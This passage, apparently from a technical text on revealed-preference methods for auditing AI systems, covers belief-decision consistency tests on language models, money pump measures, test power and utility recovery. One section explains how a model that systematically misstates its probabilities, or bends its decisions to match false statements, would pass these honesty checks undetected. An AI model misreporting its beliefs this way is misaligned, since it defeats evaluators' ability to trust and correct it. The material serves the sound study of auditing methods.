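The other approach is to ask the agent what it believes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a language model reads a description of a patient and states the probability that the patient has a certain condition. It makes a decision based on the same description in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second. The tester then checks whether a perturbed utility maximiser with the stated beliefs could have made those decisions. Unlike NIAS, this test doesn't require the beliefs to be accurate.

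The utility may depend on the decision and the patient's true condition, but not on the description, because a utility that could change with the description could be made to fit any decisions.

The stated probability has to meet two requirements. One is belief sufficiency, which means that among patients with the same stated probability, the decision gives no further information about who is ill. If a model states a 30% risk for a group of patients but diagnoses the condition mainly in those who have it, its decisions must draw on information that the stated probability leaves out.

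The other requirement is cyclic monotonicity. Let $d_a$ be how much more decision $a$ is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. With only two states, the average of $d_a$ over the model's decisions must never fall as the stated probability rises. The tester doesn't know $d_a$, so a linear program searches for values that make the decisions fit. The tester sorts the cases into five groups by stated probability, sets $d_a$ to 0 for one decision and 1 for another, and lets the third lie anywhere in between. For each way of assigning the 0 and the 1, the program finds the third value that makes the smallest rise in the average from one group to the next as large as possible. The largest result across these assignments is the margin $\gamma$. A positive $\gamma$ means the average can rise at every step, and a negative one means it must fall somewhere for any utility.

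Here is a small example with three groups.

| Stated probability | Diagnoses "well" | Defers | Diagnoses "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| High | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If "well" has a value of 0, "ill" a value of 1 and deferring a value of $d$, the average rises by $0.1+0.3d$ at the first step and by $0.4-0.2d$ at the second. The smaller rise is largest when the two are equal, at $d=0.6$, so $\gamma=0.28$. No other assignment of values makes the smaller rise larger. The model defers less often in the high group than in the middle one, but this is not a violation because diagnoses of illness replace those deferrals.

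Leaving the utility free makes the test more lenient. If a model's decisions had nothing to do with its stated beliefs, chance differences between the five groups would still give a positive $\gamma$ one time in six, though usually a small one. (With three possible decisions, each group is a point in a plane. Choosing the values $d_a$ amounts to choosing a direction in which to line up the points, and this can produce 20 of the 120 possible orders.)

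### Results on four diagnosis tasks

The study had four diagnostic tasks, covering structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in children. The first two used real patient or survey data, and the other two used probability models built by a pediatrician. The study tested four model configurations from 2025: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each configuration ran five times on each of 200 cases per task. It could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

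The table gives $\gamma$ for each combination, with an asterisk where the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.104* | 0.059 | 0.042* | 0.192* |
| Colic | 0.050* | 0.059* | 0.266* | 0.097* |
| Fever | 0.053 | 0.103* | −0.011 | 0.148* |
| Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

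The margin is clearly positive in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 more, the interval's lower end is zero. The only clear violation is Llama on fever, and it is small, with an interval from −0.018 to −0.005. Since $\gamma$ is the smallest of several rises, a single flat step brings it close to zero even if decisions respond strongly elsewhere. The low figures for diabetes therefore don't show that the models ignored their stated beliefs.

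Belief sufficiency did much worse. The researchers estimated the mutual information between the decision and the patient's true condition, given the stated probability. This is zero if the decision adds no information about the condition beyond the stated probability. The estimate was clearly above zero in all 16 combinations. To measure how much this mattered, they predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability, with and without the decision. Adding the decision clearly improved the predictions in 8 of the 16. It reduced squared error by an average of about 15% for Llama and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

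These failures could occur even if the models reported their beliefs honestly each time. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its stated probability typically varied by about 0.10. This makes a statement from one conversation a noisy measure of the belief behind a decision in another, so the decision can add information. A tester could reduce this problem by averaging several statements for each case. The five repetitions of a case also share the same true condition, so treating them as independent patients could inflate the estimated mutual information. The prediction test avoids a similar error by never splitting a case between the data used to fit the predictor and the data used to evaluate it.

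The probabilities an AI system states can also depend on how the tester asks. Telling Llama that it would be scored on squared error changed its stated probabilities by about 0.22, more than twice the variation between repeats. For the other three configurations, the change was about as large as the variation between repeats.

The stated probabilities also broke the rules of probability. A patient's risk should equal the average of the risks for each possible value of an unknown symptom, weighted by how likely each value is. The models' stated risks were often far from this average, and the models whose decisions best fitted their stated beliefs were not necessarily the closest to it. An agent's decisions can thus consistently follow its stated beliefs even if those beliefs contradict each other.

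### Why deliberate misreporting can pass

The central theorem of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* is that both requirements hold if and only if some perturbed utility maximiser that truly has the stated beliefs would produce the same joint record of statements, decisions and true conditions. The proof constructs this agent. By Rockafellar's theorem, cyclic monotonicity guarantees a convex penalty under which the agent makes each decision as often as the model did at each stated probability. Belief sufficiency then ensures that the agent's decisions match the patients' true conditions as well as the model's did. If a model meets both requirements, no further analysis of the same record can distinguish it from an honest agent unless the tester assumes something about its utility.

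A model's stated probabilities may still be dishonest. Suppose a model halves every probability before stating it. Two patients with the same stated risk also have the same risk in the model's view, so its decisions add no information and sufficiency holds. Halving also keeps the patients in the same order, so the five groups contain the same cases and $\gamma$ does not change.

If a model lies about its beliefs, a tester who relies on its stated probabilities will recover the wrong utility function. Suppose the model recommends treatment whenever it believes the risk of illness is above 40%, which means it treats a missed illness as 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If it states a risk of 20% when it believes 40%, the tester will put the threshold at 20% and conclude that the model considers a missed illness four times as bad.

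Comparison with the true conditions would show that the stated risks are too low, but an honest model that underestimates risk would produce the same pattern. Payoffs of known value could distinguish dishonesty from honest error, because the point at which the model switched decisions would reveal the belief it acts on. The study does not use this design because it is hard to justify any particular utility for a language model or to give one credible incentives. Even with known payoffs, a model that also adjusted its decisions to match its false statements would pass.

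## Measuring a violation and the power of the test

An exact test of cyclic monotonicity can only pass or fail a system, and either result can mislead. If 499 of a system's 500 choices fit one utility function and the other does not, the system fails, just as it would if it chose at random. If it makes only three or four choices, it may well pass whatever its values are. So a tester also needs to know how large a violation is and how likely the test was to detect an inconsistent agent.

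### The total money pump

Suppose an agent buys the bundle (1, 2) at prices (1, 2), and the bundle (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 5, but the other bundle would have cost only 4. A trader who knew this could, in each situation, sell the agent the bundle it wants and buy the other one at the same prices. The trader would earn 1 each time, for a total of 2 of the 10 units the agent spent, and end up with the same goods as before.

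Lanier and colleagues define the total money pump as the most that a trader could extract in this way:

$$\text{TMP}=\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p^t\cdot\left(x^t-x^{\sigma(t)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is any reassignment of the $T$ choices among the $T$ situations. Leaving every choice where it is extracts nothing, so the total money pump is never negative, and it is zero exactly when cyclic monotonicity holds. In the earlier example with three tasks, where the system earned 14 points and could have earned 15, it is 1 point. Matching choices to situations is a standard assignment problem, so a computer can find the best reassignment without listing them all.

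The total money pump, the amount a hypothetical trader could extract from the agent, also measures how badly the agent optimised. For any quasi-linear utility function, we can add up how much more utility the agent could have had in each situation. Lanier and colleagues prove that the smallest such total, over all these functions, equals the total money pump. In the example, if the two bundles are equally valuable, the agent gives up 1 unit of utility in each situation. If the first bundle is worth 1 more, the agent gives up nothing in the first situation and 2 in the second. The total is 2 in both cases, and no quasi-linear utility function makes it smaller.

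Half of the proof is short. The agent's waste is at least what it would have gained from the trader's reassignment, and the utilities cancel from that gain because the bundles are the same. For the other half, the best reassignment must itself be cyclically monotone, or the trader could improve on it. Some utility function therefore explains the trader's purchases, and under that function the agent's waste is exactly what the trader extracts. (Under a further assumption about misperceived prices, such a function is also an estimate of the agent's own.)

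The third equivalent quantity is overspending, which is how much more an agent with additive utility over periods spent than it needed to reach the same total utility. The smallest possible overspending, again over all utility functions, equals the total money pump. Here the agent could have bought the same two bundles for 8.

The total tends to grow with the number of choices, so we can divide it by $T$. Lanier and colleagues show that this average converges as data accumulate if the process that generates the prices and choices is stable and observations far apart are nearly independent. The limit is what a trader could earn per situation by knowing only how often each price and each choice occurs, not their order.

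The limit can be above zero for a random agent. The softmax agent described earlier values two tasks equally and, 27% of the time, picks the one that pays 1 point less. If each task is the better paid one half the time, the average settles at 0.27 points per choice. But if the tester uses the choice probabilities as the bundles, the total money pump is zero. I would report both numbers, since only the first includes the points lost to the agent's randomness.

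### Afriat's index and the money pump index

Most published studies instead measure violations of GARP, usually with Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index. Under this measure, a purchase reveals that a bundle is at least as good as another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which the record satisfies GARP. In the example, each bundle cost 5 and the alternative 4. At any $e$ above 0.8, each bundle is revealed to be strictly better than the other, which is a contradiction. At 0.8 the comparisons are no longer strict, so the index is 0.8.

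Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a money pump index. For each cycle that violates GARP, they divide the amount a trader could extract by what the agent spent in that cycle. They take the mean or median over the violating cycles. The example has one such cycle, and its index is 2/10, or 20%.

The measures agree here only because the example is symmetrical. The table adds the agent that bought computing hours and database searches, and a case from Echenique and colleagues with three purchases costing 0.1, 0.1 and 1. In the first two, the next bundle in the cycle would have cost the same as the one the agent bought. In the third, it would have cost 0.01 instead of 1.

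| Record | Total money pump | Afriat's index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symmetrical purchases | 2 of 10 spent (20%) | 0.8 | 20% |
| Computing hours and searches | 3 of 12 spent (25%) | 1 | No violating cycle |
| Three purchases, two of them ties | 0.99 of 1.2 spent (83%) | 1 | 83% for the full cycle |

The second agent satisfies GARP, so both GARP measures give it a perfect score, although its choices do not fit a quasi-linear utility. The third agent violates GARP and could lose most of its money, but Afriat's index is 1 because any reduction in $e$ breaks the ties. The index depends on the weakest step in a cycle, whereas the money pump adds up all the steps.

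Afriat's index and the money pump index measure departures from ordinary utility with a budget in each situation, while the total money pump measures departures from quasi-linear or additive utility. Lanier and colleagues connect the two approaches by treating the whole record as one purchase. The total money pump as a share of spending is then the waste that an Afriat index for additive utility would measure.

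That share has no clear meaning when a test pays the system. If the tester adds 100 points to every payment in the three-task example, the total money pump is still 1 point, but it falls from 7% of earnings to 0.3%. A better measure is points per choice, reported alongside how much the payments varied.

The money pump index is also harder to compute. Echenique and colleagues had 26 observations per household, which form about $4\times10^{25}$ possible cycles, so they checked only cycles of up to four steps. In a comment on their paper with the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the mean and median are computationally hard in general.

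Another approach is to count mistakes. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of choices that fit a single utility function, 499 in the opening example. Castillo and Freer used such a share for their students. Dean and Martin prove in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* that computing the index is also computationally hard, although standard optimisation software solves many real cases quickly. The index treats a mistake that lost 50 points the same as one that lost half a point. Dembo shows that Afriat's index, the Houtman–Maks index and a variant by Varian all lack basic properties of statistical robustness and consistency.

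### Comparison with random choosers

In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) found no consensus on how high an index should be. Researchers tend to use cut-offs of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 for Afriat's index, and Varian admitted that he suggested 0.95 mainly for sentimental reasons. How impressive a score is also depends on the design, because some designs make high scores easy to reach.

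In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating agents that choose at random from the same menus and finding the share that fail. For cyclic monotonicity with tasks and payments, we can calculate this share exactly if every menu offers the same tasks and no two ways of assigning tasks to situations earn the same total payment. Among all records with the same tally of how often the agent picked each task, only the one with the highest total payment passes. With $n$ tasks and $T$ situations, there are $\binom{T+n-1}{n-1}$ tallies and $n^T$ possible records, so a random chooser passes with probability $\binom{T+n-1}{n-1}/n^T$.

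| Situations | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| 5 | 19% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

A pass in three situations is therefore almost no evidence that choices fit a single utility function, while ten situations are enough to catch nearly all random choosers. The power of published tests varies just as much. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices had a 43% chance of passing one test and a 0.05% chance of passing another. Allowing errors also reduces power. For one test in that paper, the chance that random choices would pass rose from 9% to 26% with one error allowed, and to 41% with two. No random dataset passed in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024).

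Researchers often use a measure called predictive success, which is the pass rate of real agents minus the pass rate of agents that choose at random. A value near zero means the real agents pass about as often as the random ones. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports predictive success for a language model, along with three other power checks.

Predictive success describes a group of agents, so to judge a single agent, Cherchye and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the agent chooses at random. They shuffle the agent's choices among the budgets and count how often the shuffled record scores at least as well as the real one. In one example with nine observations, Afriat's index is 0.984, and 2.5% of the 362,880 possible shuffles score at least as high. This is fairly good evidence against random choice, even though the record violates GARP.

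The test can use other measures in place of Afriat's index. With the total money pump, the test becomes simple for tasks and payments, because shuffling does not change the best possible total. The p-value is the share of shuffles that earn at least as many points as the system did. In the three-task example, the six possible arrangements earn 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 7 points. The system earned 14, so the p-value is 2/6. Its choices fail cyclic monotonicity, but the test cannot distinguish them from random ones. Even a perfect score would have given 1/6, which is another reason to use more situations.

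This test also catches a system that ignores points and always picks debugging, because shuffling its choices changes nothing and its p-value is 1.

### Power against a more plausible agent

The size of the payments does not affect the test's power against the random choosers in the table. Payments that differ by hundredths of a point give the same power as payments that differ by tens of points. But real systems are rarely that random, and the size matters a great deal against a more plausible kind of inconsistency.

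Suppose a system values debugging 3 points more than translating under one wording of the question and 8 points more under another. The tester mixes the two wordings at random across ten situations, each with a different bonus for translating. If the bonus is below 3, the system always debugs, and if it is above 8, the system always translates. The wording affects its choice only when the bonus is between 3 and 8.

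| Bonus for translating | Random chooser passes | This system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 2 points | 1.1% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 9.5 points | 1.1% | 19% |
| 3.25 to 7.75 points | 1.1% | 1.1% |

All three designs have a power of 99% by Bronars's benchmark, but this system would always pass the first. If the payments never change, even a system that chooses at random always passes.

GARP tests have a similar weakness. When one budget contains another, two choices that each spend the full budget cannot violate GARP. If a tester only raises the budget each time and keeps relative prices fixed, any system that spends its full budget will pass, so the tester learns nothing from a pass.

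The benchmark can also understate power. Echenique and colleagues studied two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households and found that 396 violated GARP. When they simulated households that divided the same spending at random, only three or four violated it. They point out that purely random behaviour can look very close to rational, and that there are many ways to be irrational and no obvious one to use as a benchmark.

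One alternative is to draw each simulated choice from those that real subjects made in the same situation. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) reports both this benchmark and Bronars's, with 10,000 simulated datasets for each. For AI systems, an auditor could draw from the answers of several models. I think it is more useful to simulate the specific failure the auditor worries about, such as the dependence on wording described above.

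Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many randomly drawn budgets a tester needs to detect any agent whose choices differ from the hypothesis by at least a given amount on average, so they need not choose a particular alternative. They assume that choices change smoothly with prices, so that enough observations determine behaviour everywhere. With four goods, halving the departure to be detected raises their bound on the number of budgets more than a hundredfold. They present this mainly as a result about what is possible, because a tester rarely knows how smoothly an agent's choices change. The smoothness assumption may fail for a language model, since a small change in the prompt might change the answer abruptly.

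### Sampling error

Gauthier and colleagues define the size of a test as the highest probability of rejecting an agent that fits the hypothesis. An exact test has size zero for an agent that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But if the tester estimates choice probabilities from repeated calls to a model, a consistent agent can fail by chance.

Halving the standard error of an estimate takes four times as many calls. If the conclusion is meant to cover different wordings, the tester should also sample many of them, because a thousand calls with one wording give a precise estimate for that wording and no information about others. At temperature zero the answers to one wording may all be identical, but that doesn't make the result more general.

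The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for a chosen cycle sum. The tester resamples the recorded calls with replacement, recalculates the sum, and repeats this a few thousand times. If each wording has many calls, resampling whole wordings is better, because answers to the same wording tend to be alike.

The estimate of the total money pump is biased upward because it is the largest of many noisy sums and cannot be negative. Even a perfectly consistent system will often have a positive estimate, and a simple bootstrap interval will not correct this.

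Checking each cycle separately is no better. Ten situations form about 1.1 million cycles, so if every true sum were zero and the tester checked each at the 5% level, more than 50,000 would look like violations. Dividing the 5% by the number of cycles would prevent this but leave almost no power. A better test calculates one statistic for the whole record, as Melo and colleagues did, and simulates how large it could be by chance. Shuffling the individual answers among the situations is a simple and usually cautious way to do this. It imitates a system that ignores the payments, whose true cycle sums are all zero. If the real total money pump exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) develops a formal test for the stricter hypothesis of random utility.

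Echenique and colleagues had a different source of error, since households used coupons and the exact prices they paid were unknown. The typical violation was about 6% of food spending, or \$12.80 a month. When the researchers allowed for price errors as large as the typical coupon, they could not reject consistency for any household. Their test assumes that an extra dollar is equally valuable in every period, so it is a test of cyclic monotonicity. It also rejects too rarely by construction. In a test of an AI system, the tester sets the payments and knows them exactly, so the error is in the choices.

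More calls make it easier to tell a real violation from chance, but they also let the test detect violations too small to matter. Suppose a system picks debugging 90% of the time when it earns 5 points more than translating, and 89% of the time when it earns 6 points more. This violates cyclic monotonicity, but the total money pump is only 0.01 points over the two situations. With 100 calls per situation, the difference is about a quarter of a standard error, and with 100,000 it is more than seven standard errors. Hardly any real system will satisfy every inequality exactly, so a tester who makes enough calls can reject almost any system. The tester should therefore decide in advance how large a violation would matter, for example 0.1 points per choice, and test whether the actual violation is larger.

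### What a report should contain

A reader who wants to judge the result needs at least the following:

- the hypothesis and its numeraire, with the evidence that the system responds to payments at all;
- the menus, the range of payments, and how often the system switched between options;
- the number of situations, wordings and calls per situation, the temperature, and the model version;
- the total money pump per choice, for single answers and for choice probabilities, and the tolerance set beforehand;
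- the p-value against random choice, and the power against at least one plausible inconsistent agent;
- the worst cycle, with its payments and answers, so that others can run those prompts again.

For example, a tester might report a total money pump of 0.04 points per choice, below a tolerance of 0.1, in a design with an 81% chance of detecting a system whose values depend on wording. If that chance, the test's power, had been 10%, the same 0.04 would be weak evidence of consistency.

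## Recovering the utility from the choices

If a record satisfies cyclic monotonicity, the graph used for the test also gives bounds on the utilities. The three-task record that failed earlier passes once we change the payments in its third situation.

| Situation | A pays | B pays | C pays | The system picks | This implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | A | $U(A)-U(B)\ge 2$ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | B | $U(B)-U(C)\ge 1$ |
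| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | C | $U(A)-U(C)\le 3.5$ |

If we set the value of C to 0, B is worth at least 1 point. A is worth at least 2 points more than B, so it is worth at least 3. The choice in situation 3 shows that A is worth at most 3.5, so B is worth at most 1.5. A is therefore worth between 3 and 3.5 points, and B between 1 and 1.5.

### Bounds from shortest paths

As in the earlier construction of a utility function, the shortest path in the graph from task $a$ to task $b$, with length $\mathrm{dist}(a,b)$, gives the tightest upper limit on how much more $b$ can be worth than $a$. The shortest path back gives the lower limit:

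$$-\,\mathrm{dist}(b,a)\;\le\;U(b)-U(a)\;\le\;\mathrm{dist}(a,b).$$

For example, C earned 2 points more than B in situation 3, so the direct arrow from C to B has length 2. The path through A is shorter, with length 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, which is the limit we found for B.

The values are unique, up to a constant, exactly when $\mathrm{dist}(a,b)+\mathrm{dist}(b,a)=0$ for every pair. Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2007) prove this in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* for the reverse problem, in which an agent's values are given and the unknowns are the payments a planner could charge. The same argument applies when a tester knows the payments and looks for the values.

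The width of each interval is therefore the length of the shortest round trip between the two tasks. In the example, every round trip has length 0.5. Since a round trip of negative length is a violation, a record that barely passes the test gives narrower intervals than one that passes comfortably.

Two searches find the ends of all the intervals. The shortest paths from C give the highest values, 3.5 for A and 1.5 for B. The shortest paths to C, with the sign reversed, give the lowest, 3 and 1. Both sets of values fit the record, and so does their average, 3.25 and 1.25. But some combinations within the intervals don't fit. If A is worth 3, B can't be worth 1.5, because A must be worth at least 2 more than B. A tester should therefore report the bounds for every pair of tasks, not just for each task against C.

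### Choosing the next payment

Suppose the tester now offers 3.25 points for C and nothing for A or B. If the system picks A, then A is worth at least 3.25. If it picks C, then A is worth at most 3.25 and B at most 1.25, which narrows both intervals. Five choices that each halve the interval for A would reduce its width from 0.5 to about 0.016 points.

Such choices measure the utility but do not test whether one exists. When a payment difference lies inside the interval for two tasks, choosing either task is consistent with the record, so a tester who only halves intervals will never find a violation. If the tester offers 5 points for C instead, the record already implies that the system will pick C over A. Picking C would not narrow the interval, but picking A would refute quasi-linear utility. I would reserve some situations for payments like these.

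With many options, halving one interval at a time is slow. Zhang and Conitzer (2020), in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, give a faster method for a seller who sets prices and watches what an agent buys. If the agent buys at most one item, the seller first finds the value of a reference item by binary search and prices it just below that value. The seller then prices every other item near the top of the range of values it could have. If the agent buys the reference item, all the other ranges shrink a little. If it buys another item, only that item's range shrinks, but by a lot.

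With 1,024 items and whole-number values up to 1,024, the main terms of the formula give about 2,000 offers, compared with about 10,000 for separate binary searches. The method assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. A single wrong answer can permanently exclude an item's true value, and later answers may not reveal the error.

### What the payments leave open

The level of the utility is arbitrary unless an opt-out with a value of 0 fixes it, and the scale comes only from the numeraire. Suppose a system maximises $V(a)+w\,m_a$, where $m_a$ is the payment for task $a$ and $w$ is the weight it puts on a point. Its choices reveal $V/w$. A system with a gap of 3 between two tasks and a weight of 1 makes the same choices as one with a gap of 6 and a weight of 2, and the tester recovers a gap of 3 points for both. This doesn't show that the two systems care equally about the tasks unless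 a point matters equally to both. If the weight is unknown, only ratios between gaps have meaning apart from points. (An agent whose rewards build up over many steps leaves more open than the level and the scale.)

If the system gives points a weight of 0, the gap between two options can't be measured in points. Suppose the system had picked A in all three situations above. The record would imply that A is worth at least 3 points more than B and at least 4 more than C, with no upper limit, and it would give no information about B compared with C. A system that ignores points would produce this record, but so would one that values points and strongly prefers A. An interval with no upper limit is therefore a reason to offer more points and check again whether the system responds to them at all.

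The choices also don't fully determine the value of a task the system never picked. If a fourth task never appeared on a menu, any value for it fits the choices. If it appeared but the system never picked it, the choices set an upper limit on its value but no lower limit.

The same problem arises with quantities, even if we assume utility is increasing and concave. Lanier and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys one unit of a good at a price of 1. Increasing, concave utility functions fit this purchase whether they make the unit worth 1 point more than nothing or a million points more.

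Concavity helps more when the untested quantity lies between tested ones. Suppose an agent buys one database search in one situation and three in another, at 1 point per search in both. Three searches must then be worth exactly 2 points more than one. If utility is concave, the third search is worth at most 1 of those 2 points, whereas without concavity it could be worth almost all of them.

### When more choices lead to the true utility

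With a finite list of tasks, more data will eventually determine the gaps in utility between them if the payments vary in the right way. Lanier and colleagues prove that the recovered values converge, up to a constant, for every option the agent keeps choosing. Their result requires the process generating the data to be stable and the payments to cover a range without breaks.

Breaks in the range of points offered permanently limit precision. Suppose A is worth 3.25 points more than C, and the tester only offers whole points. The system will pick A when C comes with 3 extra points and C when it comes with 4. If these are the only two tasks, more data will not narrow the interval from 3 to 4.

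Recovery is harder when the options form a continuum, such as all possible bundles or lotteries. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) consider an experimenter who offers pairs of options to an agent with a continuous preference who never makes a mistake. The tested options eventually come as close as we like to every possible option. After each finite set of choices, the experimenter fits a continuous preference that explains all the choices so far. The sequence of fitted preferences may still converge to complete indifference, whatever the agent's true preference.

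A preference fitted to an agent's choices can take any form between the tested points. Suppose an agent always prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 1, but the experimenter never offers 0 or 1. After any finite number of choices, some continuous preference fits them all but ranks 0 above 1.

Monotonicity prevents this. It requires both the agent's preference and the fitted ones to respect a known direction of improvement, such as more of every good or more money. Suppose the agent strictly prefers $x$ to $y$. With enough data, the experimenter will have tested an option slightly worse than $x$ against one slightly better than $y$, and the agent will have picked the one near $x$. Any monotone preference that fits this choice must also rank $x$ above $y$. With this restriction, every sequence of fitted preferences converges to the true one.

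Recovering the preference is still not the same as recovering a utility. Decision theorists often prove that a preference has only one utility function of a given kind, up to level and scale. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that this uniqueness is not enough. In a simplified version of their example, the true values of three options are 3, 1 and 0, and the tester scales each estimate so that the highest value is 1. The $k$-th estimate is

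$$\left(1,\;1-\tfrac{2}{k},\;1-\tfrac{3}{k}\right).$$

Every estimate represents the right preference, including over lotteries between the options, because it differs from the true utility only in level and scale. At $k=100$ the values are 1, 0.98 and 0.97, but the estimates converge to a utility function that is 1 for every option and so represents indifference between them.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert work with monetary payoffs and set the utility of the lowest amount to 0 and that of the highest to 1, which keeps the scale of the utilities from shrinking to zero. For a broad class of preferences that respect the order of monetary payoffs, the utilities then converge whenever the preferences do.

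In a test of cyclic monotonicity, the numeraire provides a known direction of improvement and a fixed scale, but it does not rank the tasks.

### Two ways to allow for mistakes

In the original third situation, A paid 4 points, B paid nothing and C paid 2. With these payments the record fails by 5 points, and no quasi-linear utility fits it. The tester can still look for the utility that comes closest, but the result depends on how the tester measures closeness.

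In *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, Allen and Rehbeck (2020) allow each choice to fall short of the best one by up to $\varepsilon$ units of the numeraire. A linear program finds the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which some utility function fits. In the example, the shortfalls of the three choices must total at least 5 points, so the smallest $\varepsilon$ is 5/3. With C's utility set to 0, the only utilities that fit at this $\varepsilon$ are −1/3 for A and −2/3 for B.

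Lanier and colleagues instead minimise the total points lost over all the choices, which equals the total money pump. Another linear program then bounds each gap. The result is much less precise, since A may be worth anything from −2 to 3 points and B anything from −4 to 1. Each row of the table below loses 5 points in total.

| Value of A, B and C | Lost in situation 1 | Lost in situation 2 | Lost in situation 3 |
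|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3, −2/3, 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| −2, −4, 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The record does not show whether the system made three moderate mistakes or one large one. The first method gives a single answer only because the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ leaves no slack in the worst cycle. If the tester allows each choice to lose 2 points instead of 1.67, A and B may each be worth anything from −1 to 0.

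Allen and Rehbeck also separate uncertainty about the utility from uncertainty about what the agent will do next. They assume that future choices may fall as far short of the best as past ones did. In the example, if none of the tasks carries a payment, all three are within 1.67 points of the best, so the system might pick any of them even though the method yields an exact utility function.

If the agent makes frequent random mistakes, the tester can look for the utility function that explains the most choices. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert prove in their later paper that this works if the agent picks the better option of every pair with a probability at least some fixed margin above one half. Their result also requires limits on the utility functions, such as a cap on how steeply they can rise. Convergence may be slow. Under that cap, halving the guaranteed error for bundles of three goods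 takes 64 times as many choices.

### Recovery when the agent misperceives prices

One interpretation of the last row of the table is that the system responds to the payments one situation late. Suppose it is indifferent between the three tasks and chooses only to maximize points. In situation 2 it picks B, which paid the most in situation 1, and in situation 3 it picks C, which paid the most in situation 2. If it picks A in situation 1 because it is responding to the payments of situation 3, it produces exactly this record, in which every choice is optimal for a different situation from the one where it was made.

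For errors of this type, Lanier and colleagues prove that the true utility function is among those that lose the fewest points. Let $p^t$ be the true prices in situation $t$ and $\tilde p^t$ the prices that the agent perceives. They assume the following:

- In every situation the agent chooses a bundle $x^t$ that maximises $U(x)-\tilde p^t\cdot x$, with the same $U$ throughout.
- The perceived prices, true prices and choices come from a stable process with finite variance, in which observations far apart are nearly independent.
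- The perceived prices have the same distribution as the true prices.

The utility function must also be concave, never fall as quantities rise, and have a finite average over the system's choices. When the system has to pick exactly one task from a finite list, these conditions rule out no utility function. If the payments also vary without gaps, the recovered values converge to the true ones, up to a constant.

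The case of two tasks shows why the distributions have to match. Suppose debugging is worth $g$ points more than translating, and the tester varies a bonus for translating. Minimising the points lost sets the estimate of $g$ so that the share of true bonuses below it equals the share of situations in which the system debugged. A system that misperceives the bonus debugs whenever the perceived bonus is below $g$. If perceived and true bonuses have the same distribution, the share of situations in which it debugs equals the share of true bonuses below $g$, so the estimate is correct regardless of which situations the system misperceived.

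Lanier and colleagues give three examples: an agent that knows only old prices, one that sometimes fails to notice a change, and one that guesses current prices by drawing at random from their distribution given the old ones. An AI agent that buys computing time using an outdated price list would fit these examples well. So might a model that confuses the current offer with an earlier one in a long conversation, though presenting each offer in a separate session rules this out.

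A model might also swap the payments of two tasks when it reads the menu. Such swaps satisfy the assumption if they are unrelated to the size of the payments and the tester draws the payments for both tasks in the same way.

Randomness in how an agent samples its choices can distort the recovered utility. A softmax agent behaves as if it added random noise to each payment, so the perceived payments are more spread out than the true ones. Suppose debugging is worth 1 point more than translating, and the bonus for translating varies evenly from 0 to 10 points. At temperature 3, the agent debugs in 24.8% of situations, so the tester estimates the gap as 2.48 points instead of 1. At temperature 1, the estimate is 1.31.

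If the bonus varies evenly from −4 to 6, the estimate is correct at any temperature, because errors in the two directions cancel. The tester can get this cancellation by centring the payments on the point where the system switches, or can run each situation many times and look for the bonus at which the system picks each task half the time.

A system may also underreact to payments. If it responds to only half of every difference in points, its choices still satisfy cyclic monotonicity, but every recovered utility gap is twice as large as it should be. This is the problem of the unknown weight again, and collecting more data will not reveal the underreaction.

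The assumption about errors also can't be much weaker. *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (Quah and Tserenjigmid, 2022) studies consumers who each divide a budget between goods and may misperceive prices. If the perceived prices only have to be correct on average across consumers, a single utility function can explain any dataset. If the errors instead have a stable distribution relative to the average price, the model fits exactly the same data as one in which consumers see the true prices but have different preferences. By analogy, if a language model chooses differently under two system prompts, we may not be able to tell from its choices alone whether the prompts changed its values or its reading of the payments.

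Limited attention raises a similar difficulty. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, show that an observer who knows an agent's information costs can still rule out almost no behaviour on a single menu, unless the observer also assumes some limits on the agent's possible utilities.

### A systematic error that leaves no violation

Suppose a system values translating 0.4 points more than debugging, but treats the first task on the menu as if it paid 1 extra point. The tester offers bonuses for translating that are spread evenly from −5 to 5 points. The table gives the results with unlimited data.

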